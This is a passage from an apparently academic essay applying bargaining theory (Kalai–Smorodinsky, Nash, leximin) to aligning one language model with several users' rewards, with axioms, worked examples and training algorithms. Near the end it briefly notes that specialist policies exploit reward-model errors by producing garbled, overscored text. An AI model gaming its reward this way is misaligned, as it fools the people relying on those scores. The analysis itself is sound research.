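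*Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* discusses another rule that ignores users' units. It rescales each user's utility to run from zero to one and maximises the sum. This rule also moves to (1, 0.7) here, because the total rises from 1.5 to 1.7. In the running example it selects C. Individual monotonicity therefore counts in favour of KS over two rivals that are also scale-invariant.

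KS can make one user worse off when new options raise only the other user's ideal point. Suppose we add a response E to the running example, with a reward of 20 for user 1 and 0 for user 2. The frontier becomes a straight line from B to E, which passes above C, and the ideal point moves to (20, 1). KS now gives each user 50% of their ideal reward. User 1 rises from 6.15 to 10, while user 2 falls from 0.615 to 0.5, a loss of nearly a fifth. Under equal gains, both users rise slightly, from 0.94 to 0.95.

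If a looser cap on the KL divergence had made E available, user 2 would have a fair complaint. User 1 could reply that keeping the old outcome would have given user 1 only 31% of what was now possible, while user 2 kept 62%. Equal gains ensures that no user ever loses from an improvement, but here it leaves user 1 with less than 5% of their best case. Chen and Hooker similarly describe the motivation for KS as a form of fairness that allows for some people's gains being harder to provide than others'.

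No rule that is symmetric, weakly Pareto optimal and scale invariant can avoid this conflict. Consider a rectangular feasible set with corners (0, 0), (0.8, 0), (0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.2). Scale invariance lets us rescale the rewards to turn the rectangle into a square. In the square, symmetry requires equal rewards, and weak Pareto optimality then requires the far corner. Undoing the rescaling gives (0.8, 0.2).

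Now suppose the rectangle is enlarged to the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The triangle contains the rectangle, whose far corner lies on the triangle's sloping edge. The triangle is symmetric without rescaling, so each user must get 0.5. User 1 drops from 0.8 to 0.5 although the change only added options, which violates strong monotonicity. Individual monotonicity permits the drop because user 2's ideal point rose from 0.2 to 1.

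Kalai's 1977 theorem implies the same conflict, because the only rule it allows is equal gains, which is not scale invariant. A symmetric and efficient rule therefore cannot both be independent of the users' units and guarantee that new options never make a user worse off.

### Options that nobody will choose

In the running example, the KS policy mixes B and C and never gives A, but deleting A still changes the outcome. User 1's ideal point drops from 10 to 8, and the outcome moves to (5.33, 0.67), where the policy gives C two thirds of the time and B one third. Having A available therefore raised user 1's reward by 0.82 and lowered user 2's by about 0.05.

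| Available responses | KS (user 1, user 2) | Nash (user 1, user 2) | Equal gains (user 1, user 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 6.15, 0.62 | 8, 0.5 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| A removed | 5.33, 0.67 | 8, 0.5 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| E added | 10, 0.5 | 10, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.95 |

This sensitivity is deliberate, since Kalai and Smorodinsky wanted user 1 to be compensated for giving up A. Their view is persuasive when user 1 could plausibly have received A. It is much less persuasive when A is a strange text that no operator would deploy and that user 1's reward model scores too highly. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts, so somebody has to decide which ones count towards the ideal point, and that decision affects the outcome.

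KS keeps part of the independence condition. Removing unchosen options changes nothing as long as the disagreement point and both ideal points stay where they are, because the line stays the same and meets the frontier at the same place. The only two unchosen outcomes that can influence the result are therefore the best case for each user. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) singles out KS without individual monotonicity, using a restricted version of Nash's independence axiom and a condition on the disagreement point.

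An extreme option can also do only limited harm. If neither user's best policy puts the other user below the disagreement point, a coin toss between the two policies gives each user at least half their possible gain, and KS guarantees at least as much. Adding E already reduces user 2 to that minimum, so raising E's reward from 20 to 2,000 would leave user 2 at 0.5.

That guarantee depends on how we define the ideal point. Kıbrıs calculates each user's best case using only outcomes that leave nobody below the disagreement point, and mentions a 1978 variant by Kalai and Rosenthal that uses every feasible outcome. Chen and Hooker use the wider definition, as do Han and colleagues, who compare each group with the best predictor for that group alone. The difference has not mattered so far because no response in the example has a negative reward.

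Suppose we add a response F instead of E, with a reward of 20 for user 1 and −5 for user 2, perhaps an answer that user 1 loves and user 2 finds offensive. Under the narrower definition, user 1's ideal point is still 10, since any policy that gives user 1 more would leave user 2 worse off than the reference model does. The outcome remains (6.15, 0.615). Under the wider definition, user 1's ideal point is 20, and the outcome moves to (8.33, 0.42). User 2's reward falls by almost a third, to below the floor of one half, because user 1 would enjoy a response that user 2 hates.

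The wider definition is easier to use because an engineer can train a policy for one user and ignore the other. But it lets a user strengthen their claim by wanting things at the other's expense, which seems a poor basis for a claim. The narrower definition is the better default, although it has a weakness when the reference model already favours one user.

### A user who cares little

KS counts a user who barely cares as much as one who cares a great deal. It gives each user 62% whether user 2's single unit of reward represents a mild preference about tone or a correct answer about medication. If user 2 is nearly indifferent, moving from C to the KS outcome lowers user 1's reward by 1.85 for a gain that hardly matters.

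The rule is undefined when a user has nothing to gain, because the fraction then has a possible gain of zero in its denominator. Han and colleagues assume that every group can improve on the baseline, which excludes this case. When a user can gain only slightly, a trivial change in reward can still be a large change in the fraction, and the rule may greatly reduce the other user's reward to achieve it.

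One reply to this objection is that the size of the fitted rewards does not measure how much each user cares either. Another is that people can easily manipulate a plain sum of utilities by rescaling the ones they declare, as *Twofold Optimality* points out. Under KS, multiplying all of one's declared utilities by ten has no effect.

KS can still be manipulated in subtler ways. Suppose user 1 acts as if C, the compromise, were worth 6 instead of 8, while A stays at 10. The rule then gives C about 91% of the time instead of 77%, which raises user 1's true reward from 6.15 to 7.27 and lowers user 2's to 0.55. To do this through pairwise choices, user 1 would mainly need to pick A over C about 98% of the time instead of 88%. This is an instance of the result about bending. Kıbrıs notes that when people divide goods, they gain under both KS and Nash by acting less risk-averse than they are, and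 undervaluing a safe compromise is a way of doing this.

The outcome also depends on whether we apply KS to each subject separately or to all subjects together. Suppose the two users ask about tax and poetry equally often and want incompatible answers to both. Getting their way on tax is worth 9 to user 1 and 1 to user 2, and on poetry the values are reversed. If we apply KS to each subject separately, every question becomes a coin toss and both users get half of their best case. If we apply it once to both subjects together, user 1 gets their way on tax, user 2 gets theirs on poetry, and each gets 90% of their best case. So the rule can take account of how much a user cares about one subject compared with another, but not if we apply it prompt by prompt.

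KS still takes no account of whether one *person* cares less than another about everything. Chen and Hooker's objection to scale invariance therefore applies to KS as much as to Nash, and it is sound whenever an operator has independent evidence about how much users have at stake, for instance because one group asks for medical advice and another for party games. The operator could then equalize gains on a scale that reflects the evidence, or use one of the asymmetric versions of KS that Kıbrıs mentions. Without such evidence, giving each user the same fraction of their maximum possible gain is a defensible convention, but it does not show that the users care equally.

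### Gauthier's relative concessions

*Morals by agreement* (Gauthier, 1986) gives the best-known philosophical defence of the rule. It treats justice as the outcome of an ideal bargain among rational people. Each party starts from an initial bargaining position, claims the most they could get from cooperating, and then offers concessions until they can agree on a joint strategy. Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible.

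A party's relative concession is the share of their possible gain that they give up, (m_i − J_i)/(m_i − d_i). This equals 1 minus the fraction in the KS formula, so minimizing the largest concession is the same as maximizing the smallest fraction. In the running example, each user concedes 38%. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) calls the two principles twins.

The concessions need to be relative. Measuring them in units of reward would give the equal-losses rule, which leaves each user the same distance below their ideal point. In the example, that rule selects (9.2, 0.2), where each user gives up 0.8, so user 1 keeps 92% of their best case and user 2 keeps 20%. The equal-gains rule has the opposite bias, and both rules depend on the users' units.

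Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, uses this to argue for KS. An arbitrator might consider equal gains and equal losses both somewhat fair, and want each person to get at least the smaller of the amounts those two rules would give them. For two people, KS is the only scale-invariant rule that always guarantees this. In the example, the guaranteed amounts are 0.94 for user 1 and 0.2 for user 2, and KS gives each user far more than their guaranteed amount.

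To prove that no other scale-invariant rule gives this guarantee, we rescale the rewards so that both users have the same possible gain. Equal gains and equal losses then both select the KS outcome, so any rule with the guarantee must select it too. A scale-invariant rule must therefore also select the KS outcome on the original scale. The Nash solution has a similar guarantee, described in the previous section, which concerns the sum and equal gains. An arbitrator therefore has a reason to choose Nash when torn between efficiency and equality, and KS when torn between two ideas of equality. Rachmilevitch shows that for three or more people no scale-invariant rule can give the KS guarantee.

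Gauthier's argument requires that rational bargainers would actually settle on equal relative concessions, not just that these would be a reasonable compromise. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (2009) says that whether the theory is compelling depends essentially on whether this principle is workable and compelling. Work on explicit bargaining procedures gives limited support to that requirement. Kıbrıs describes a 1986 result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky in which two people take turns making offers and their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they become more patient. Hervé Moulin designed a procedure in 1984 that leads to the KS outcome. What rational people would agree to therefore seems to depend on the procedure, and users of a language model don't follow one. For them, KS has to be justified as a principle of arbitration, by the monotonicity condition and Rachmilevitch's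 guarantee.

Critics have also questioned the claims that the parties bring to the bargain. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* examines whether the fixed social inequalities in Gauthier's scheme are acceptable. Users of a language model may have unequal claims for reasons unrelated to merit. For example, user 1's reward rose by more than 60% when E became available, only because the model could now produce something user 1 liked very much.

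The starting position raises a similar problem. Hardin calls Gauthier's theory partial because it covers only the distribution of gains from joint endeavours, and Chen and Hooker warn that an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome even if everybody bargains rationally. Suppose the reference model in the running example gives A half the time and D the other half, so the disagreement point is (5, 0). KS then gives user 1 a reward of 8.23 and user 2 a reward of 0.44, compared with 6.15 and 0.615 before. The rewards change only because user 1 starts with a higher reward, since the responses and the users' preferences are the same.

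Here the narrower definition of the ideal point gives user 2 less, because it excludes any policy that leaves user 1 with less than 5 and so lowers user 2's best case from 1 to 0.69. With the wider definition, user 1 would get 7.62 and user 2 would get 0.52. Under the 2011 axiomatization, it is fair for a user to get more when their disagreement point rises. That is reasonable if the user is entitled to the starting position. The entitlement is weaker when the reference model serves a user well because people like them wrote most of its training data. An operator in that situation should consider a different disagreement point before choosing a rule.

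## Theory: what fails with three or more users

Making the fractions equal and making the lowest fraction as high as possible lead to the same policy with two users but can lead to different policies with three. With three users, no rule keeps all the properties that Kalai and Smorodinsky proved for two.

### A three-user example

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in French or Spanish. User 1 reads only French, user 2 reads only Spanish, and user 3 reads both. Each user's reward is 1 if they can read the answer and 0 if they can't, so the French response gives rewards of (1, 0, 1) and the Spanish one gives (0, 1, 1). The reference model answers in a language none of them reads, so the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0). The ideal point is (1, 1, 1), so each user's fraction equals their expected reward.

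If the policy answers in French with probability p and in Spanish with probability q, the rewards are (p, q, p + q). These are equal only when p and q are both zero. A rule that requires strictly equal fractions would therefore select the reference model, although tossing a coin between French and Spanish is better for all three users.

Bargaining theorists usually avoid this by assuming that reward can be discarded. The rule can then reach (½, ½, ½) by tossing the coin and discarding half of user 3's reward. This is odd, because it hurts user 3 and benefits nobody else. It also might not be possible with a language model, because the operator would need answers that are worse for user 3 and no worse for the others.

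Maximising the lowest fraction never requires waste but sometimes allows it. When reward can be discarded, the rule ranks (½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 1) equally because they have the same lowest fraction. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest fractions, which are also equal, and then the third-lowest, so it selects (½, ½, 1).

### Roth's impossibility theorem

Leximin has a drawback too, because adding an option can lower a user's reward even when no user's best case changes. Suppose the model learns English, which users 1 and 2 read and user 3 does not, adding a response with rewards (1, 1, 0). The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1). Leximin now uses each language a third of the time and gives everyone ⅔, so user 3 drops from 1 to ⅔.

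Roth proved in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979) that, with three or more users, no rule satisfies all three of Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity. Restricted monotonicity means that nobody loses from new options that leave the disagreement point and everyone's ideal point unchanged.

The language example proves Roth's result for three users. Before the model learns English, every Pareto optimal policy always answers in French or Spanish, so user 3 must get 1. Afterwards, swapping any two users leaves the set of possible rewards the same, so all three must get equal rewards by symmetry, and each must get ⅔ by Pareto optimality. User 3's reward therefore falls from 1 to ⅔, which violates restricted monotonicity. Roth's own proof covers any number of users n > 2. It starts from one response that suits everyone except user 1 and another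 that suits everyone except user 2, then moves to a larger symmetric problem in which each user gets (n − 1)/n.

The proof does not use scale invariance, so putting rewards on a common scale would not avoid the theorem. The theorem also applies to the equal-gains rule, which satisfies strong monotonicity, a stronger condition than restricted monotonicity, and is therefore only weakly Pareto optimal. In the example, where each user's maximum possible gain is 1, the equal-gains rule also gives (½, ½, ½) if reward can be discarded.

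One of the three conditions must be dropped, and restricted monotonicity seems the easiest to give up here. User 3 used to get the full reward of 1 because this took nothing from the other two. Once English is available, keeping user 3 at 1 would hold users 1 and 2 at ½. User 3 has lost a lucky advantage, which is a weaker complaint than losing reward for no one's benefit.

### Leximin and Imai's theorem

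Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, showed that leximin applied to the fractions is the only rule that satisfies Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance, a weakened form of individual monotonicity, and the condition that removing unchosen options changes nothing as long as the ideal point stays the same.

Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, states the weaker condition. A user must not lose from new options that leave unchanged every combination of rewards available to the other users, not just each one's best case. With two users this is the same as the original condition, because there is only one other user, but with three it is weaker. Adding English gives users 1 and 2 a new combination, (1, 1), so the condition allows user 3 to lose. It does not allow user 1 to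 lose, because French and Spanish already allowed users 2 and 3 to have (1, 1), and user 1 in fact rises from ½ to ⅔. In a separate paper on asymmetric leximin rules, Driesen describes the condition as meaning that no bargainer can gain by destroying their own utility.

The procedure is simple when the feasible set is convex and reward can be discarded. We scale each user's largest possible gain to 1, then raise all the gains equally from the disagreement point until some can go no higher. We fix those gains, keep raising the rest, and repeat. Each round fixes at least one user's gain, so there are at most as many rounds as users. In the example, the first round ends at (½, ½, ½), and the second raises user 3's gain to 1.

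A weakness of leximin is that a tiny change in the options can produce a large change in the outcome. With only French and Spanish available, leximin gives users 1 and 2 a reward of 0.5 each and user 3 a reward of 1. If we add a response worth 0.505 to users 1 and 2 and nothing to user 3, leximin uses it about half the time, because this raises the lowest reward from 0.5 to 0.5025. Everyone then gets 0.5025, so user 3 loses almost half of their best case, while the other two gain a quarter of a percentage point each. If the new response were worth 0.495 to users 1 and 2 instead, leximin would not use it, and user 3 would stay at 1. Errors in learned rewards can easily exceed this difference of 0.01, so the large change could happen by accident. Strictly equal fractions with discarding would only move everyone from 0.5 to 0.5025, because that rule already discards the reward that user 3 loses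 under leximin.

### Equal fractions and new users

Someone who values monotonicity more than efficiency can keep equal fractions for any number of users. A characterization credited to the economist Uzi Segal requires only weak Pareto optimality, along with symmetry, scale invariance and restricted monotonicity. If reward can be discarded, equal fractions is the only rule that meets these conditions. The proof is much like the one for two users, but it also enlarges the feasible set slightly to make the equal-fractions outcome Pareto optimal, as in the proof of Kalai's theorem about equal gains.

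William Thomson reached the same rule by asking what should happen when somebody new joins. His *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983) requires that if supporting an additional person takes sacrifices, everybody should contribute. Only the many-person version of KS satisfies this requirement together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance, continuity and anonymity (the names of the users don't matter). Pareto optimality must be the weak kind here, unless we exclude problems like the language example. *Population Monotonicity and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (1989) explains the requirement as solidarity. The newcomer's claims are as legitimate as anyone's, the original group has the same options as before, and no member of that group should gain because another had to make room.

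Leximin violates this condition. Suppose users 1 and 3 can each get up to 1, but their rewards cannot add up to more than 1.5. Every rule that treats them alike and wastes nothing gives them ¾ each. User 2 then arrives and competes only with user 1, so that their rewards cannot add up to more than 1. Equal fractions gives all three users ½, so each original user gives up ¼. Leximin and the Nash solution both give (½, ½, 1), so user 1 loses ¼ and user 3 gains ¼.

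Under equal fractions, user 3 gives up ¼ that neither of the others receives. That is hard to defend to user 3, even though user 3's gain seems undeserved. An operator who signs up new users every day might still want to guarantee that no existing user gains when newcomers crowd another. But a rule that provides this guarantee and meets Thomson's other conditions wastes reward.

Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, state that KS has no axiomatic setting for three or more objectives. But Thomson's theorem gives one for equal fractions, and Imai's does for leximin.

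### Between equal gains and equal losses

Rachmilevitch defended KS for two people on the grounds that it always gives each of them at least the smaller of the amounts they would get from equal gains and from equal losses. The same University of Haifa working paper argues that an arbitrator has no compelling rule for three or more parties. Rachmilevitch reuses the rescaling step from the two-person proof to conclude that KS is the only scale-invariant rule that could give this guarantee. Rachmilevitch then states that KS does not give it for more than two people, but omits the example that would show this "for the sake of brevity".

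There seems to be no such example. Suppose reward can be discarded, and let k be the fraction of their largest possible gain that all users get under KS. The feasible set is convex and no policy is better than KS for everyone, so there are nonnegative weights under which no policy has a higher weighted average gain than KS. Let ā be the average of the users' largest possible gains under the same weights. The average gain under KS is then kā. Equal gains gives everyone the same amount, at most kā. Equal losses subtracts the same amount from everyone's largest possible gain, at least (1 − k)ā.

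Under KS, a user whose possible gain is at least ā gets at least kā, so does no worse than under equal gains. A user whose possible gain is below ā falls short of that possible gain by less than (1 − k)ā, so does no worse than under equal losses. This holds for any number of users.

If the rewards in the French and Spanish example are measured in units that make the possible gains 10, 1 and 1.5, equal gains gives each user 0.91 and equal losses gives (9.09, 0.09, 0.59). The smaller of the two amounts for each user is 0.91, 0.09 and 0.59, respectively. KS with discarding gives (5, 0.5, 0.75), which is more for every user.

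The claim that only one rule works fails with three or more users. Leximin never gives any user less than strictly equal fractions would, so it also provides the guarantee. An arbitrator who also wants Pareto optimality would choose leximin in this example, where it gives (5, 0.5, 1.5). The Haifa argument is therefore more favorable to KS with many users than its conclusion suggests.

### One user who can hardly be helped

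Leximin helps user 3 because raising user 3's reward doesn't lower anyone else's. It doesn't solve the problem when a small gain for one user requires large losses for everyone else.

Suppose a popular response is worth 1 to each of ninety-nine users and −1 to user 100, perhaps because user 100 has built a workflow around the format of the reference model's answers. Another response is worth 0.01 to user 100 and nothing to the rest. Everybody gets zero under the reference model. The equal-gains rule gives the popular response about 0.5% of the time, and every user gains about 0.005. Under KS, the ninety-nine also gain about 0.005 each if the ideal point counts only policies that put nobody below the disagreement point, and about 0.01 if it counts every policy. One user therefore limits everyone's gain to about 0.01 or less under either rule. Leximin doesn't change these results, because giving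 the popular response more often would make user 100 the worst-off.

The two rules give different results if the popular response is worth 0 to user 100 instead of −1, meaning it neither helps nor harms them. The equal-gains rule still limits everyone to about 0.01, because user 100 can never gain more than that, while KS gives everyone half of their best case. So KS protects the majority from a user with little at stake, but not from a user whom the popular response harms.

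Chen and Hooker describe a similar conflict after a natural disaster. Sending repair crews to the cities first restores power to more households but may leave rural customers with very long blackouts. They prefer leximin to plain max-min as a measure of fairness, because plain max-min doesn't penalize lowering other badly-off people to the level of the worst-off. But they combine leximin with the total, because leximin alone still allows any loss to others, however large, if the worst-off person gains.

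Another reply is to leave out users who have nothing to gain. KS can't be used to compute a fraction for a user whose possible gain is exactly zero anyway. But an estimated gain is hardly ever exactly zero, so the operator would need a threshold, and what a threshold of 0.05 in fitted reward means depends on the user's scale, which KS was meant to make irrelevant. The operator must also decide whether users who are left out are still guaranteed to be no worse off than under the reference model. If they are, user 100 keeps the veto. Otherwise, the model gives the popular response every time and user 100 ends up at −1.

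The veto is justified only to the extent that the disagreement point is. A user who would lose correct medical answers because of a change has a good claim to be protected from it. The claim is much weaker if the user would only lose a style of bullet point they had got used to, so an operator could reasonably set that user's disagreement point lower.

### How many people share a preference

Max-min rules and KS depend only on the lowest user score, so adding an exact copy of a user never changes the outcome. If 900 users can read only French and 100 can read only Spanish, both rules choose each language with probability 1/2, and they would do the same if the split were 999 to 1.

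This protects a small linguistic minority as much as a large one, and it prevents a faction from improving its position by registering a thousand extra accounts. But a single account with unusual tastes counts for as much as everyone else put together, and opening one account is easy. The coin toss is also easier to defend as fair to the 900 when it is between two language communities than when the other side is one person who wants every answer in rhyme.

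Weights are the usual remedy. Driesen characterizes weighted versions of leximin, which raise users from the disagreement point at different speeds. With weights of 9 and 1, the French readers get their language 90% of the time. That seems sensible when no compromise exists, but the same weights can move the rule away from a good one. Suppose a bilingual answer gives both groups 80% of their best case. Unweighted KS selects it. The weighted rule requires the larger group's fraction to be nine times the smaller group's, so it gives the French readers 97%, a gain of 17 percentage points, and the Spanish readers 11%, a loss of 69.

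The Nash solution takes account of group size without added weights, because every member of a group contributes a factor to the product of gains. It would give the two groups 90% and 40% here. Chen and Hooker describe a family of rules called α-fairness that runs from the plain sum (α = 0) through Nash (α = 1) towards max-min as α grows. When these rules are applied to fractions of the possible gain, their results don't depend on the users' scales. Without the bilingual answer, the French readers would get their language 90% of the time with α = 1, 75% with α = 2 and 55% with α = 10. As Chen and Hooker point out, α has no obvious meaning outside the formula, so an operator would find it hard to justify choosing 2 instead of 3.

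### Choosing among finished models

The theorems of Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Imai assume a convex feasible set, which randomized policies always provide. But an operator who must release one of five trained models has only five points to choose from. Sending each conversation to a randomly chosen model makes the set convex, and this is often the simplest solution. The operator can't do this when everyone must get the same model, for instance because the operator has to certify it.

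John Conley and Simon Wilkie extended the KS and equal-gains rules to non-convex sets in 1991. If reward can be discarded, a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set at a single point, even if the set is not convex. With only a handful of models, however, that point usually won't match the rewards of any of them.

*The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) uses a rule that Jens Hougaard and Mich Tvede proposed in 2003, called the efficient max-min solution. The rule selects the Pareto optimal option whose lowest fraction is highest. In the earlier two-user example, with rewards of (10, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (8, 0.5) for C, it selects C, whose lower fraction is 50%. Mixing options would have raised this to 62%.

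Requiring Pareto optimality matters more when there are few options. If we add a model that gives (5, 0.5), each user gets exactly half of their best case, so the model lies on the line. But C gives user 1 more and user 2 the same, so picking the model closest to the line would be a mistake. Binois and colleagues illustrate the same problem.

Ties are also harder to resolve without randomizing. If the operator must release either the French or the Spanish model, one user gets nothing and the other two get everything either way, so leximin ranks the two models equally. 長久 and 田中 (2000), in *ナッシュ交渉問題におけるImai解の公理化*, a Japanese paper on the axioms behind Imai's rule, accept that the rule can select several outcomes when the feasible set is not convex. They assume that users who don't know which of these outcomes they will get judge the selection by the one that is worst for them, and they include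 an axiom based on this assumption.

With a finite list of models, one can use ranks instead of rewards. Binois and colleagues measure each objective by the share of candidates that do no better on it, then maximise the lowest share. Applying this rule to users removes the distortion from a reward model that flattens out near the top, because any change to the rewards that preserves a user's ranking leaves the shares the same. KS cannot remove this distortion. But the shares depend on which other models are on the list. For example, an operator who adds ten slight variations of one user's favourite model to the list alters the result for everyone.

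## Theory: computing the rules for a language model and estimating best cases

An operator who can train a new model, instead of picking one from a list, must search an enormous space of possible policies. The operator also needs values for the disagreement point and the ideal point. Garrido-Merchán observes that designers must specify the disagreement point for every party but usually leave it implicit.

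### The algorithm

Once each user has a reward model r_i, the KS rule takes four steps.

1. Sample responses from the reference model on a representative set of prompts, score them with r_i, and average the scores to get d_i.
2. For each user, train a specialist policy on r_i alone, sample from it, and average the scores to get m_i.
3. Replace each reward with (r_i − d_i)/(m_i − d_i). Its average under any policy is then F_i, user i's fraction of the possible gain.
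4. Find the policy with the highest minimum F_i by alternating between two operations: train the policy on a weighted sum of the scaled rewards, then move weight towards the users with the lowest fractions.

Leaving out the division in step 3 gives the equal-gains rule. Leaving out the subtraction as well gives raw max-min, the objective of MaxMin-RLHF.

Step 4 works because the lowest of several numbers is also their lowest possible weighted average, the one that puts all the weight on the smallest. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use this to turn a max-min problem with a KL penalty into a minimum over weights. For the KS rule, the same step gives

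max over π of [min_i F_i(π) − β KL(π ‖ reference)] = min over λ of max over π of [Σ λ_i F_i(π) − β KL(π ‖ reference)],

where the weights λ_i are nonnegative and sum to one. Swapping the maximum and the minimum is legitimate because the expression is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. For fixed weights, the inner problem is ordinary preference training with a single reward, so it has the usual closed form:

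π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( Σ λ_i r_i(x, y) / (β(m_i − d_i)) ).

The subtracted d_i cancels, as constants do in the single-user formula. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes that constants also cancel when training proceeds in successive steps. The disagreement point therefore affects the outcome only through the possible gains and the weights.

To find the weights, we start with equal ones, multiply each λ_i by exp(−ηF_i) for a small step size η, rescale them to sum to one, and repeat. In the running example without a penalty, equal weights make C the best response, with a weighted score of 0.65 against 0.5 for A and B. User 1 then gets 80% of their best case and user 2 gets 50%, so weight moves to user 2. Once user 2's weight passes 8/13, B becomes the best response, user 1 gets nothing, and weight moves back. Training keeps switching between C and B and never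 settles on the KS policy. Over many rounds, though, C is the best response about 77% of the time, the same share it has in the KS mixture, so the operator could keep the successive models and randomize between them. A KL penalty removes the need for this, because each set of weights then has a single best policy that changes smoothly with the weights.

Wang and colleagues also avoid most of the training. A specialist trained with the same β already gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref·e^(r_i/β), so a weighted product of the specialists' probabilities gives the combined policy. Wang and colleagues then only have to learn the weights, which they estimate from responses sampled from the reference model. For the KS version, each specialist's exponent would be λ_i/(m_i − d_i), and the reference model's exponent would be whatever makes all the exponents sum to one.

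*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) adapts weights on groups of users but trains directly on their choices, without fitting rewards first. *Projection Optimization* (2025) instead trains towards a target level c for every reward. If c differs from the best achievable minimum reward by δ, the policy's minimum reward is at most (√m + 1)δ below that best value, where m is the number of rewards.

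These guarantees are weaker in practice. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the convergence argument for this kind of training assumes exact best responses, whereas engineers optimise a neural policy approximately, using a learned estimate of value. Leximin is even harder because each round needs new training, and small errors make it difficult to tell whose fractions cannot rise further. Han and colleagues propose leximin for more than two groups but leave its efficient computation to future work.

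### How the penalty brings scale back

Multiplying a user's rewards by a constant leaves the KS rule's result unchanged only if it also leaves that user's specialist unchanged, and it does change a specialist trained with a fixed KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, a user's rewards for them are 1 and 0, and β = 1. The specialist gives the better response with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, so the user's expected reward rises from 0.5 to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. If we multiply the rewards by 4, the specialist gives the better response 98% of the time and the gain is 1.93, which is 8.3 times the original gain instead of 4 times. Because the larger rewards outweigh the penalty more, the specialist moves further from the reference model, and dividing by the possible gain no longer cancels the multiplier.

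This error favours users whose rewards are larger numbers. Suppose the reference model gives responses X, Y and Z equally often. User 1 likes only X, which is worth 4 to them, and user 2 likes only Y, which is worth 1. With β = 1 throughout, the algorithm gives X about 47% of the time and Y about 39%. If both rewards were 1, it would give X and Y 47% each. User 1's specialist is more extreme, which raises user 1's ideal point, so user 1 needs more of X to reach the same fraction.

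A fixed KL budget solves the problem. We let every specialist move the same KL distance from the reference model, choosing β separately for each so that it uses the whole budget. Multiplying a user's rewards by 4 then multiplies that user's β by 4 and leaves the specialist unchanged. In the two-response example, with a budget of 0.11, the specialist picks the better response 73% of the time at either reward scale, and its gain rises exactly fourfold, from 0.23 to 0.92. We can keep the penalty in step 4 because it now applies to unitless fractions, but we should tune its β until the final policy uses the same budget. Otherwise the ideal point and the compromise would have different KL limits.

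Best-of-N sampling is an approximation that takes little compute. We draw N responses from the reference model and keep the one that r_i scores highest. The choice depends only on how r_i ranks the responses, not on the scale of r_i. For every user, the resulting policy has a KL divergence from the reference model of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16.

MPO also has a problem with reward scales. Wang and colleagues warn that a user whose rewards are lower than everyone else's on every response would alone determine the minimum. To prevent this, they subtract β log E[e^(r/β)] from each reward, where the average is over the reference model's responses to that prompt. They say this puts the rewards on a shared scale, but the subtraction doesn't correct for one user's rewards being multiplied by a larger number than another's.

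The subtracted quantity is the highest value of reward minus penalty that the user's specialist can achieve, so the method is an equal-losses rule that minimises the largest shortfall from a specialist. Equivalently, it selects the policy whose largest KL divergence from any specialist is as small as possible. Suppose two users want opposite responses from the two-response model, with a reward of 4 for user 1's favourite and 1 for user 2's. With β = 1, the method gives user 1's favourite 74% of the time. If the rewards were equal, each user would get their favourite half the time.

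### Estimating each user's best case

Training one specialist per user takes too much compute when an operator has thousands of users. The operator could instead train one for each cluster of similar users. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) offers another substitute, a small portfolio of policies built to cover many weightings of the rewards. The operator could score every policy in the portfolio with r_i and use the highest average score as m_i.

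Such shortcuts tend to underestimate m_i, which disadvantages user i. If the best policy found for user 1 in the running example reached 8 instead of 10, user 1 would lose as much as when A was removed. Users with unusual tastes would lose most, because a small portfolio covers them poorly.

A specialist trained by direct preference optimization needs no separate reward model. Its implicit reward is β log(π_i/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. The possible gain then equals β times the sum of the two KL divergences between the specialist and the reference model, one in each direction. In the two-response example, these are 0.11 and 0.12, which add up to the gain of 0.23.

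Overestimating m_i is more dangerous, and it is likely if nothing limits how far the specialist can move from the reference model. Training the specialist to maximize r_i can lead it to text that r_i scores highly by mistake, so the rule favors users with bad reward models. Suppose user 1's reward model gives a garbled text a score of 40, and the operator uses 40 as user 1's ideal point but excludes the text from the final policy. The KS outcome moves from (6.15, 0.615) to (9.09, 0.23), and user 2 drops from 62% of their best case to 23%.

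A KL budget reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. A text that the reference model produces once in a million responses can reach a probability of about 18% within a budget of 2. The effect also depends on the type of preference model. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares a reward model, which pools information across comparisons, with a pairwise model, which learns each pair of responses separately. In a toy example with K responses, the bound on the pairwise model's errors is larger by a factor of order √K, which leaves more error for optimisation to exploit.

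Another defence is to estimate rewards cautiously. In *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback*, Zhong, Deng and colleagues (2024) build a confidence set around each user's fitted rewards and select the policy that does best under the least favourable rewards in those sets. This penalises responses that are rare in the data. But applying the same caution to the ideal point under KS would lower m_i most for users who supplied few comparisons, which would weaken their claims.

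### A user with little left to gain

Even an unbiased estimate of the possible gain can cause trouble when the gain is small, because the rule divides by it. Han and colleagues prove how estimation error affects the result for their predictors. With high probability,

lowest fraction achieved ≥ best possible lowest fraction − (C/Δ)·r.

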